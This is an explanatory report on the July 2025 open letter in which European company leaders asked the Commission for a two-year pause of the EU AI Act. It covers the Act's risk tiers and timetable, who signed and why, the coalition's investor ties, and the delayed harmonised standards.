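# The European chief executives' call for a two-year pause of the EU AI Act

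## The AI Act and its timetable in July 2025

On 3 July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, published an open letter about the EU's law on artificial intelligence. They asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", as Kroet reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). This would postpone the dates from which rules already enacted begin to apply. The Commission refused the next day, but in November 2025 it proposed a partial delay, which became law in July 2026. Whether the request had merit, and how much the companies eventually got, depends on what the law required, of whom, and from what date.

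The *EU AI Act* (2024) is formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, without national laws to implement it. It covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It exempts military systems and pure research.

Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system, as defined in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer uses the system professionally. A software firm that sells a tool for screening CVs is a provider, and an employer that runs job applications through the tool is a deployer. An employer that puts its own brand on the tool, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties.

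### The risk tiers

The Act sets stricter requirements for uses of AI that pose greater risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, its public guide to the law, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans outright. There were eight bans in July 2025, and the 2026 amendment added a ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The original eight include bans on social scoring, scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, recognizing emotions in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and predicting crimes from a person's profile alone. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

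High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones, and companies may sell them only under strict requirements. Much of the argument about the timetable concerns this tier. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

A CV-screening tool falls into the high-risk class through Annex III, which lists eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The employment entry covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so the same text classifier is not covered when a company sells it for sorting invoices. A system in a listed field is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document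 that judgement and register the system. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, which probably excludes most tools that score or rank applicants.

AI in a medical device falls under the other route, Annex I, which lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, machinery, toys and lifts. The AI is high-risk by this route only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product law already requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. If the maker may assess a device alone, the device's software does not become high-risk this way. Annex I also has a separate list for cars, aircraft and trains, to which the Act applies mostly through later changes to each sector's own rules.

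The third tier consists of transparency duties. Chatbot providers must ensure that users are told they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must ensure that the output is marked in machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is one. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones, as they would for a chatbot that interviews job applicants.

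The Act sets almost no duties for the remaining AI systems, which the Commission expects to be the majority. The main exception in 2025 was that all providers and deployers had to give their staff a sufficient understanding of AI.

### What a high-risk provider must do

The provider of the CV tool and the maker of the surgical device face the same core requirements. They must:

- run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use;
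- train and test it on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases in those data;
- write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and give deployers usable instructions;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it, overrule it and stop it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must also meet the usual requirements of product regulation. It must have a quality management system, sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and keep documentation for ten years.

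Before sale, a system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. The CV firm carries out its own assessment and then registers itself and the tool in an EU database. The surgical device already goes to a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state, for examination under medical-device law. The same body also checks the AI requirements, so the device's provider depends on that body's schedule as well as its own.

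Deployers have fewer duties. An employer using the CV tool must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures in each case.

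### General-purpose models

Large language models fit these tiers badly because the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter for them. Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations, as Marcelin and Killmayer recount in *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service. The chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems.

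A GPAI provider has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary calculations used to measure computing effort. Providers of systemic-risk models, open-source or not, must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

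The Commission alone supervises this chapter, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. One product can fall under both regimes. If the CV firm builds its tool on another company's language model, the model company answers to the AI Office and the CV firm answers to a national authority.

### Standards and the Code of Practice

The requirements for high-risk systems are deliberately general. Data must be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy "appropriate", which is too vague for an engineer to test a product against. EU product law fills the gap with harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, any provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers (the "presumption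 of conformity").

Standards are voluntary, but a provider without one must still comply and describe in its documentation how it did so. This creates more work and less certainty for most Annex III systems. Providers of biometric systems also lose the option of self-assessment, because Article 43 requires an outside assessor when no standard exists. The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and none was available when the chief executives wrote.

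The Act lets providers of GPAI models rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Code is legally weaker because, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) points out, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but it came out on 10 July, a week after the letter.

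### In force, but not yet applicable

The AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German commission on workplace safety and standards. The Act was then law, but companies had no duties under it until its provisions began to apply, which they were to do in stages over the next three years. Recital 1 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also distinguishes the Act's entry into force from the staggered application of its provisions.

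In the summer of 2025, hardly anyone distinguished the Act's entry into force from its application. The letter, as quoted by Out-Law News, asked for a pause "before key obligations enter into force", and within a few lines it also referred to postponing "the enforcement" of the Act and to rules "due to take effect". Reuters' *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) described parts of the Act as coming into force that August, and Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* gave 2 August 2025 as the date the whole Act entered into force, a year after it actually did. Even the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* uses "come into force" for the rules that were to apply from August 2026.

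The confusion matters for judging the request. By 3 July 2025 the Act had been law for eleven months and its bans had applied for five, so a pause could only delay duties that did not yet apply.

A Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the rules for GPAI models would take effect on 2 August 2025, but that the powers to enforce them would start a year later, on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Commission could not fine a provider that broke the rules.

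### The timetable as adopted in 2024

Article 113 of the Act sets one general date of application, 2 August 2026, and then lists exceptions. With the exceptions in place, the calendar facing the chief executives was this:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI, the eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models; rules on supervisory bodies; penalties, except fines for GPAI providers |
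| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems; transparency duties; enforcement powers and fines for GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems |

All four dates still stood in July 2025, though the 2026 amendment moved the two high-risk ones. The day before the letter, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard was already telling clients, in *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025), that the roll-out was "no longer certain", because officials were considering a mechanism to delay the dates if compliance tools such as the Code were not ready.

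The Act is more lenient with products already on the market. A GPAI model that reached the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems get a larger concession. Under Article 111 as adopted, a system on the market before 2 August 2026 falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using a CV tool from 2025 for years without the high-risk rules applying to it, provided its design did not change significantly. If legislators moved this cut-off along with the start date, a postponement would exempt more systems as well as give companies more time.

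When the letter came out, the GPAI duties were due to apply in thirty days, the Annex III rules in thirteen months and the Annex I rules in twenty-five months.

### Who can change the dates

The Commission can change some parts of the Act itself through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Article 97 lists the provisions it can change this way. For instance, the Commission may add uses to Annex III within the existing fields, or adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk. Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, is not on the list, so the Commission cannot change those dates by delegated act.

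Moving a date therefore requires a new law under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes the law, and the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, can each amend it. Nothing changes until both have adopted the same text. They usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a negotiation that the Commission also attends. In line with this procedure, the chief executives urged the Commission "to propose" a clock-stop.

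For the original Act, this route took three years. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to the documentation service European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The two reached an informal deal in December 2023, and their formal votes followed in March and May 2024. A short amendment can move faster, but the Commission could not have changed the nearest date by itself, even if it had agreed with the whole letter. Unless Parliament and Council had both acted within the month, the GPAI duties would have applied on 2 August 2025 as written.

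## Establishing what the letter asked for and who signed it

The letter is about 600 words long, and the full text is on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, the coalition that organised it. The signatories addressed it to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues: Henna Virkkunen (technology), Stéphane Séjourné (industry) and Valdis Dombrovskis (whose job includes simplifying EU law). Parliament and the Council would both have to pass any delay, but the signatories did not write to them, presumably because only the Commission can propose one.

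### The request

The signatories complained about EU rules in general, writing that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were upsetting Europe's balance between regulation and innovation. They said this endangered the growth of European AI companies and other industries' ability to use AI at the scale global competition demands. They did not name any unclear article of the AI Act, give an example of overlapping rules, or estimate the cost.

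The signatories' main request was for the Commission to propose a bill pausing the AI Act for two years, so that companies would have a fair chance to prepare and legislators could simplify the rules further.

These two purposes, implementing the rules and simplifying them, conflict. A company preparing to comply wants the text to stay as it is so that it can build its tests and documentation around it. If it expects the text to be simplified, it has a reason to delay that work. The signatories linked the two purposes through the "digital omnibus", a bill the Commission was preparing to amend several digital laws at once. They wanted the bill to bring "a decisive pivot" towards more proportionate rules, and the pause would give legislators time to work them out.

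The signatories asked to delay two sets of duties, those on high-risk systems and those on GPAI models. The request to delay the GPAI duties was bolder, because they were thirty days away and had not been part of the Commission's discussions. *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an MLex news report from three weeks earlier, said those discussions had so far concerned only the high-risk rules. The signatories justified delaying the GPAI duties by pointing out that the Code of Practice had yet to appear.

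The letter leaves the scope of the pause unclear. The pause was to cover "obligations on e.g. high-risk AI systems", so the two sets may have been only examples. The signatories did not say whether they also wanted to postpone the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes, which were due in August 2026 too. They did not define "key obligations" or mention the Annex I rules, due a year later, or the Article 111 cut-off for systems already on the market. A later cut-off could have helped some companies more than the extra time.

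The signatories asked for a fixed two-year pause, which would run in full even if the standards and the Code arrived after six months. In this respect, the request differed from most earlier proposals for a delay.

The signatories also told the Commission that they had "detailed proposals", but the letter does not include them and the coalition does not appear to have published them. The closest published document comes from one signatory, the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies. *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (October 2025) recommends changes to the AI Act and to EU rules on data, cybersecurity and other digital matters. The Forum wrote only for itself, so its paper cannot show what Airbus or BNP Paribas had in mind in July.

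None of the signatories called for repeal. They listed "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages and wrote that AI must "of course" be subject to "simplified and practical regulation". RCR Wireless, in *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, concluded that the signatories accepted the Act's principles and objected to its mechanics. That reading is slightly generous, because they wanted to simplify both the high-risk and the general-purpose AI rules, and simplification can remove duties as well as clarify them.

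One signatory, Hugo Weber of the e-commerce software company Mirakl, was more specific. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) quotes him as saying his firm was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". His first objection was that nobody could say what counts as a "substantial modification", the step that turns a deployer into a provider with much heavier duties. The Act does define the term, roughly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A company must still work out whether retraining a purchased tool on its own data qualifies. Weber's second objection was that authorities in 27 countries interpret the Act differently, which raises costs for a company that sells in all of them. The Commission could address the first objection with guidance, without a pause,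 and a pause alone would not address the second.

### How many signed

Press reports gave between 44 and 50 signatories, and the organiser's page later showed 58. Much of the difference comes from timing. According to Firstpost's *European firms in panic over EU’s AI Act*, the Financial Times obtained a copy signed by the heads of 44 firms. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) gave "46 top executives", which became the most common figure. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of European CEOs call for postponement of EU's AI law* reported that 46 had signed by Thursday morning, which suggests that names were still coming in. Quinn counted 49 in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, and RCR Wireless listed 50.

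The reports also counted different things. Four of the 50 names on the RCR Wireless list are the coalition itself and three associations, which leaves 46 companies. That number matches AFP's figure, but heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* describes the 46 as "companies, forums and associations". If heise online is right, 46 was an early total that happens to match the number of companies on a later list. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) has the safest wording from the day itself: "representatives from more than 45 organizations".

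The organiser's page has eight names that are missing from the list of 50. Six are companies (Autone, Circus, CM.com, Freepik, Photoroom and TNG Technology Consulting) and two are associations (the Dutch Startup Association and ASD, which represents Europe's aerospace and defence industry). This brings the final total to 52 companies, five associations and the coalition.

"Chief executives" is also a loose description. The signatories called themselves "leaders of European companies", and the organiser's page gives no job titles. Most ran their companies, including Guillaume Faury of Airbus, Christophe Fouquet of ASML and Ola Källenius of Mercedes-Benz. But Grazia Vittadini was chief technology officer of Lufthansa, and Daniel Gebler held the same post at the online grocer Picnic. Bernard Charlès of the software company Dassault Systèmes and Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis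 were former chief executives.

Christian Bruch signed the letter as chief executive of Siemens Energy, a maker of turbines and grid equipment that Siemens spun off in 2020. Siemens itself did not sign, although Kroet named it among the signatories and other accounts repeated this.

### What the signatories stood to gain

The signatories fall roughly into four groups. The letter does not explain what any individual company wanted, so the last column of the table is inferred from each group's business and the Act's categories.

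| Group | Number | Examples | Rules most likely to concern them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, financial and consumer companies | 15 | Airbus, BNP Paribas, Philips, Carrefour | High-risk rules, mostly as deployers |
| Software firms, online businesses and start-ups | 34 | Personio, Celonis, Brainly, Mirakl | High-risk rules, often as providers |
| Companies known mainly for their own generative models | 3 | Mistral, Black Forest Labs, ElevenLabs | GPAI duties; marking of synthetic content |
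| Associations and the coalition | 6 | German AI Association, ASD | Those of their members |

Most of the companies in the first group use far more AI than they sell. Any of them that screens job applicants with software would be a deployer of a high-risk system, with fairly light duties. Annex III also covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, so the bank BNP Paribas and possibly the insurer Axa are more exposed. Philips makes medical devices, so the Annex I rules matter more to it, and those were still two years off. Mercedes-Benz and Airbus had less to gain than their prominence in the headlines suggests. Most of the Act could not apply to cars and aircraft until sector rules changed, so a pause would have made little immediate difference to their products. Südzucker, a sugar producer, probably had an even smaller direct stake.

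The heaviest high-risk duties fall on providers, which are more common among the software firms. Personio sells personnel software and Brainly runs a learning platform, and Annex III lists both fields. A two-year pause would have let such companies put off the cost of a conformity assessment for any tool in these fields until 2028, which would have most helped those without a large legal department.

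Mistral's interest is the easiest to identify. It develops large language models, so the GPAI duties were about to apply to it directly. A pause would have brought it less relief than the thirty-day deadline suggests, because the first year carried no fines and existing models had a longer deadline. Black Forest Labs, which generates images, and ElevenLabs, which generates speech, faced a duty to mark synthetic output from August 2026. The letter covers that duty only if its "e.g." is read broadly enough to include it.

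For companies that build on other firms' models, a pause on the GPAI rules would have had a drawback as well as benefits, because it would have postponed their right to technical information from the model providers. Weber worried more about losing the models altogether. He told Sifted that European companies would be "less performant" if OpenAI or other American providers withdrew from the EU over its rules. On that view, a company like Mirakl would have gained from lighter duties on its suppliers even where it had no such duties itself.

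### Why Siemens and SAP stayed out

Siemens and SAP, two of Europe's largest technology companies, were founding partners of the coalition but are not on the list. Both were nonetheless dissatisfied with the Act. In an interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published shortly after the letter, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch called the Act "one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind", as quoted in Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025).

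Busch had declined to sign an industry letter asking for a pause because it did not go far enough. According to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, he saw no point in stopping the process only to bring in a stricter version of the same law later, and wanted legislators to use the time for substantive changes. It is not quite certain which letter he meant. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* links his refusal to a letter from companies including Google and Meta, neither of which signed the 3 July letter. The osna.fm description fits the coalition's letter better but does not name it.

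If Busch did mean this letter, his objection is a little unfair, since the signatories asked for simplification as well as time. But they left the details of that simplification to unpublished proposals, and a pause was the only concrete measure in the letter. Busch was right that the Commission could have granted the pause in full without changing any of the Act's duties.

Busch wanted Europe to reform its data rules before investing heavily in data centres. He called the Data Act, an EU law on access to the data that connected products generate, "toxic" for digital business models. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, agreed that the EU should revise its rules. He warned against copying America's spending on infrastructure and said that no customer's AI project at SAP had failed for lack of data-centre capacity. Klein's reasons for not signing are less clear, because reports of the interview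 attribute the refusal to sign only to Busch.

The disagreement was about tactics and did not last. In 2026 Siemens and SAP joined Ericsson, Nokia and the signatories Airbus, ASML and Mistral in a permanent lobby group with direct access to von der Leyen, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. The group wants faster deregulation and easier mergers.

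### The coalition behind the letter

The EU AI Champions Initiative began less than five months before it published the letter, at the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and companies hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Its organisers discussed the initiative there with von der Leyen and the leaders of fifteen member states, according to the launch announcement in Nordic Life Science, *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’*. They were already asking for a "drastically simplified AI regulatory framework", and the July letter turned that aim into a specific request.

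The announcement lists 71 founding partners, and 35 of them appear among the signatories. The other 36 include Volkswagen, Deutsche Bank, Deutsche Telekom, Infineon, Novo Nordisk and Spotify. By July the coalition had grown to 110 companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), so fewer than half of its members signed. Companies can stay off an open letter for many reasons, as Busch's case shows, so their absence is not evidence that they supported the original timetable. But the letter did not represent the whole coalition, or European business as a whole.

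At the launch, the coalition also said that investors had "earmarked" €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years. This commitment was weaker than it sounds, because the more than 20 investment firms were "ready to spend" the money only once Europe had a suitable framework for AI and "viable investment opportunities", and the sum included funds they had already raised. Von der Leyen nevertheless presented EU money as a "top up" to the pledge, Fortune (2025) reported. The €150 billion equals three-quarters of the €200 billion she hoped to mobilise for AI. When a reporter later asked for details, a coalition spokeswoman replied only that the investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion", according to Communications of the ACM's *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*.

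The same article describes the coalition as "not an altogether European entity". General Catalyst, a venture capital firm headquartered in Cambridge, Massachusetts, leads it, and two New York investment firms, Blackstone and KKR, also play key roles. In *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025), General Catalyst called it "paramount" to simplify regulation and remove barriers to the growth of AI.

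General Catalyst had also invested in several of the signatories. It led Mistral's €468 million funding round in June 2024 and took part in Black Forest Labs' first round the same year, according to a Sifted article that BeBeez republished. *From La Famiglia to GC Famiglia* (2025), published by General Catalyst, lists Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service, as another of its companies and reports that the firm has invested more than $1.8 billion in Europe in its current fund cycle. The firm invested in Mistral again in September 2026, in a round that valued the company at €21 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2026).

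Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who signed for the coalition, runs General Catalyst's European business and sits on Mistral's board. Her company profile, General Catalyst's *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, also lists Personio among her early investments and mentions her contribution to the AI Act debate under the heading of lobbying. In June 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, more than 150 executives signed an earlier open letter against Parliament's draft. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* names her as one of the letter's initiators, and Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*, reports that the head of Siemens signed it.

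These ties matter most for the GPAI half of the request. Few signatories had to comply with the GPAI duties, but Mistral did, and the coalition's leader was a Mistral director and investor. The ties do not make the letter's arguments wrong, and General Catalyst is open about backing European AI companies.

### Earlier calls for delay

Others had proposed a pause before the chief executives did. In spring 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council's meetings, asked industry groups how to simplify EU digital law. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE were among those at its April round table. Poland's summary, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), dated 2 June, lists a "stop-the-clock" among the ideas that stakeholders had raised repeatedly. The EU had just used this device to postpone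 corporate sustainability rules. For the AI Act, it would delay the dates "if compliance tools like standards are not available".

Ministers discussed the idea in Luxembourg on 6 June, where Poland's Dariusz Standerski promoted it. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that Czechia proposed two more years for some parts of the Act that did not yet apply, and that Germany was open to extending deadlines because the standards were late. The companies later requested a pause of the same length as Czechia's proposal. *AI Regulation* also reports that Virkkunen warned that even discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules, but did not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready in time.

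Standerski wanted a narrower measure than the one in the letter. He told Bertuzzi on 11 June that governments were asking for "enforcement under some conditions", and he warned against an unconditional pause. The condition was that standards and the Code had to be in place when the corresponding duties began. He also thought any delay could tempt companies to slow down work on the standards, which they help to write. A fixed two-year pause would not counter that temptation, and the chief executives' letter does not address it.

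American business supported a delay from the start. On the day of the Luxembourg meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce endorsed one, arguing that the Act was too vague and penalised the American developers whose models European companies depend on. On 26 June CCIA Europe, a trade association, urged EU leaders to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". Agence Europe noted that its members are mainly large American companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* quotes a commentary from a privacy professionals' association saying that the US government had reportedly asked for a halt to enforcement as well. European trade bodies were also pressing for changes. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) dates its campaign to simplify the Act to early 2025.

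Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). In late June he called it "confusing" that the rules were to take effect without common standards, and his office confirmed that he would raise the matter with other EU leaders that week.

His stand prompted a letter from start-ups. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it within days and gathered close to 30 supporters, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), which published the text on 30 June. The supporters included leaders of the AI companies Synthesia, Lovable and Legora, and several investors. Julia Elf, a co-founder of Schildt's new company, argued that large companies could afford the lawyers and compliance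 staff that the Act requires, while start-ups might move abroad or lose investors. On 3 July, many of Europe's large companies also asked for a pause.

The Commission refused the request on 4 July. On 9 July academics and civil-society groups published EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which opposed any delay.

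## Checking whether the rules could be followed in time

The signatories' best argument was that the rules would take effect before companies had what they needed to comply. For high-risk systems, companies mainly lacked the harmonised standards, though national authorities and official guidance were also running late. For GPAI models, they mainly lacked the Code of Practice. The argument turned out to be much stronger for high-risk systems than for GPAI models.

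### How European bodies write a harmonised standard

Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, a guide that they have since updated, divide the process into six steps:

1. Request. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular parts of a law and sets a delivery date. The bodies can refuse, but they usually accept even when they doubt the date.
2. Drafting. For the AI Act, this is the job of CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has met since June 2021. CEN and CENELEC do not pay its experts, who must reach consensus before a draft can move on.
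3. Public enquiry. The national organisations collect comments on the complete draft and vote on it. The comments often conflict, and a very poor reception can force the experts to rewrite large parts and hold a second enquiry.
4. Formal vote. The national organisations accept or reject the revised text. A rejection can start another round of drafting.
5. Publication. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale.
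6. Assessment and citation. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

Companies get the presumption of conformity only after the sixth step. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If a CV tool follows a cited standard, an authority that doubts it must show that it breaks the law.

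AI is also hard to standardise. The Act requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", and a standard has to explain how a provider can judge that. Pouget and colleagues compare this with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million. They expect the AI standards to describe procedures that rely on expert judgement, because high-risk AI is too varied and too new for such limits. The standards must also deal with harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A trade-union expert says in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, that earlier harmonised standards dealt only with product safety.

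### Two missed deadlines

On 22 May 2023, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The subjects closely match the duties of high-risk providers and include risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act, so the experts began work on the standards while the law could still change.

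The expected delivery date then slipped repeatedly. The committee's chair first forecast a delay in August 2024. In April 2025 the standards bodies said the work would extend into 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025). Later forecasts appear in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) and in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials.

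| Date of forecast | Expected delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | End of 2025 | Pouget and colleagues |
| November 2024 | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Pouget and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Partly in 2026 | Kroet |
| May 2025 | Most standards shortly after 2 August 2026 | Pouget and colleagues |
| September 2025 | First standards in the second half of 2026 | Council of the EU |
| October 2025 | Last quarter of 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |

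By the time the chief executives wrote, press reports of the committee's internal timeline indicated that most of the standards were due after the Annex III rules would apply. The reports also suggested that the first batch would cover only part of the requirements.

The Commission had set a second deadline that the committee could not reasonably be expected to meet. On 23 June 2025, ten days before the letter, Virkkunen signed the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which updated the request to match the final text of the Act and gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August, about ten weeks. None of the requested standards had yet reached public enquiry. The September presentation to national officials listed the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision.

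After missing the August deadline as well, CEN and CENELEC took shortcuts. In October 2025 their boards asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft approved at public enquiry could skip the formal vote, leaving the experts to address any comments in the next version of the standard. Several key people involved in the work opposed the move, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025).

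The drafts were still far from ready that winter. In December, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, the quality-management draft was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. Experts were rewriting the cybersecurity draft because the Commission had found that it could not yet serve as a harmonised standard, and were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk-management draft. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported that six of the main drafts had still not entered enquiry in early 2026. The quality-management standard came out in October 2026, two months after the original date for the Annex III rules. Marcelin and Killmayer reported that month that the rest were still under development.

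The signatories were therefore right about the high-risk standards, but it is less clear whether the gap justified a two-year pause. Pouget and colleagues think that providers should ideally have the standards about a year before the rules apply. Under the mid-2025 forecasts, that would have meant delaying the Annex III rules by a little over a year, and the Annex I rules by less, since they were not due until August 2027. But every forecast had proved too optimistic, and most of the standards were still missing in October 2026, so two years looks less excessive than it did when the signatories asked for it.

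### Late authorities and guidance

Each member state also had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority enforces the rules on AI systems. A notifying authority approves and monitors the notified bodies that assess products such as the surgical device.

Most governments were late in appointing the authorities that would supervise companies. In May 2025, it was still unclear who these would be in at least half of the 27 states, Kroet reported in *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight* (2025). An AI Office official told her that about 95% had at least chosen a structure. A week before the deadline, most states were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Germany was among those that missed the deadline, Kroet (2025) reported a few days afterwards.

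Progress over the next ten months was modest. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, counted nine states that had named both authorities, twelve that had named one or had published plans, and six that had named neither. Greece was among the six, although it had been one of only five countries to send a national regulator to a meeting of the EU's AI Board in March 2025.

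This mattered less to most companies than the missing standards did. The CV firm assesses its own tool, so it can do that work in a country with no market surveillance authority, although no authority there can answer its questions or fine it. The surgical device's maker is in a worse position because it cannot sell the device without a notified body's approval. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some states were behind in appointing the authorities that approve these bodies for AI devices. The maker can hire a notified body from another member state, but delays in several countries could still create a queue.

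The Commission also missed a deadline. Article 6 of the Act required it to publish guidelines, with examples, on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, but in mid-December 2025 it was still holding workshops to collect input. The guidelines were not yet due when the chief executives wrote. Even if published on time, they would have left the provider of a borderline product only six months to comply after learning that the product was high-risk.

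The EU's legislators later accepted much of this argument. Recital 2 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to the late standards and the late national arrangements, but it does not call compliance impossible.

### Complying without the standards

Defenders of the original timetable could reply that the standards are voluntary. A provider may work directly from the text of the Act, with help from lawyers, published guides or its own engineers. The Act's requirements had been public since July 2024, so companies had two years to prepare.

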